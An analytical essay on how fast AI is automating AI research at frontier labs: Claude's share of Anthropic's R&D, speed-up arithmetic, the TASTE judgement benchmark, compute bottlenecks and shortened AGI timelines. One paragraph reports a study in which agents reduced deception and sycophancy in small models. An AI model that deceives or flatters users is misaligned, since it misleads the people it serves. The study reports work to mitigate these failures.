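Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Staff still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The company says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

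A rise that fast should speed up research, but the effect has been modest so far. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), says that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's products and systems, and that AI has made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The two statements are compatible. Suppose AI speeds up a share $a$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by

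$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast. At a company that trains models, a lot of the remaining time is spent waiting for runs to finish and deciding what to run next. Agents can't do much to shorten the wait, but whether they can take over the decisions is an open question.

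### Choosing what to try

When researchers can measure success clearly, AI systems may not need good judgement, because they can try many things and keep what works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

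This is trial and refinement under the best conditions. The models were small, so each attempt took little compute, and a score immediately showed whether it had helped. Few decisions about a full-scale training run can be tested this easily.

Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested judgement without that feedback in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate of 77% for a human.

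The best model's score of 60% is weak evidence of skill, because guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Luck is even more likely because this was the best of several models. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although it shares the top of Epoch's index. This kind of judgement evidently doesn't improve automatically as benchmark scores rise.

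An earlier test at Anthropic, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments from real research sessions, gave a more hopeful result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step within a project may be easier than comparing two whole projects, since the results so far narrow down the sensible options. The researcher may also have been wrong, so these figures don't measure how often Claude was right.

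Models' forecasts of training runs showed that they have some of the knowledge that good judgement requires. But Zhao and colleagues point out that today's research agents usually train every run to the end, whereas a person would stop the hopeless ones. When the forecasters in their study saw several agents' progress on each research task, they could also rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. For a single agent's attempt, they did no better than assuming its score would not change.

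Better judgement about which ideas to test reduces the number of experiments a team needs. Suppose that ideas come in pairs, one good and one useless, and that a team can test only one from each pair. To find ten good ideas, it needs 20 experiments on average if it guesses, about 17 if it chooses correctly 60% of the time, and 13 if it chooses correctly 77% of the time. Human-level judgement would save about a third of the experiments compared with guessing. That saving hardly matters when an experiment takes an hour on one chip, but matters a great deal when it takes a tenth of a company's computing for the year.

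In practice there are hundreds of ideas to choose from, so good judgement could save much more. The calculation also assumes that the experts are right about which ideas are good. If they are often wrong, a model that disagrees with them may have better judgement than its score suggests.

The weakness on *TASTE* probably matters more for safety than for capability. A developer trying to lower the loss gets a clear number after every experiment and can make up for poor judgement by running more experiments. It is much harder to measure whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tested, so agents may speed up capability work first.

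### Will chips become the bottleneck?

Once AI systems can do researchers' work, a company could have as many researchers as it wants, but it would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data whether this limit would slow progress, because the answer depends on how close to full scale the experiments have to be. Forethought is more optimistic because progress in algorithms didn't slow when near-full-scale experiments became rarer.

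Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on this question is inconclusive. Epoch's account of GPT-5 supports the worry, since OpenAI apparently lacked the computing power to test its new methods on a larger model. The acceleration in the index is harder to interpret. It came just as research budgets were outgrowing the training runs behind the best models, which let companies run more experiments close to full size. We would expect progress to speed up at that point if such experiments were the bottleneck. But the invention of reasoning models also explains the acceleration, and researchers could develop those on fairly small models.

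Anthropic's modest speed-up is also consistent with a shortage of chips, but a shortage of good judgement would produce much the same result. To tell which is responsible, a company would have to give some teams more AI help but no more computing power, then compare their progress with that of other teams. No company has published such a comparison.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run, which people tend to forget when they discuss unlimited AI researchers. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that is nearly $6 million for one person's agents. A company short of computing power therefore has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments, and past some point another agent only adds to the queue of experiments waiting to run.

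Even a strict compute bottleneck would leave room for rapid progress, because the supply of chips keeps growing. If the stock of chips tripled, the ceiling from Forethought's formula would rise from six to about 17 times today's pace. Similarly, in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, as The Decoder describes it, AI systems would build their own successors at a pace limited only by computing power.

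### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development a lot. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

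In the group's forecasting model, AI automates coding first and "research taste" later. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and the group doesn't assume that it comes with good programming. An AI system with better taste learns more from each experiment, so in the model taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how soon AI acquires taste.

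The main evidence for the update is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This estimate is more relevant than a benchmark score because it reflects everything that slows research down, including the wait for experiments. But a speed-up from faster coding could level off once most of the remaining work is choosing experiments and waiting for results. The forecast depends on models soon getting much better at choosing experiments.

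The results on *TASTE* are the strongest published reason to doubt that AI systems will take over trial and error, but a test with 92 pairs of safety proposals is weak evidence for either view. If the AI Futures Project is right, models should overtake experienced researchers by the end of 2027, both on tests like this one and on larger tests that compare the models' choices with the experiments' results.
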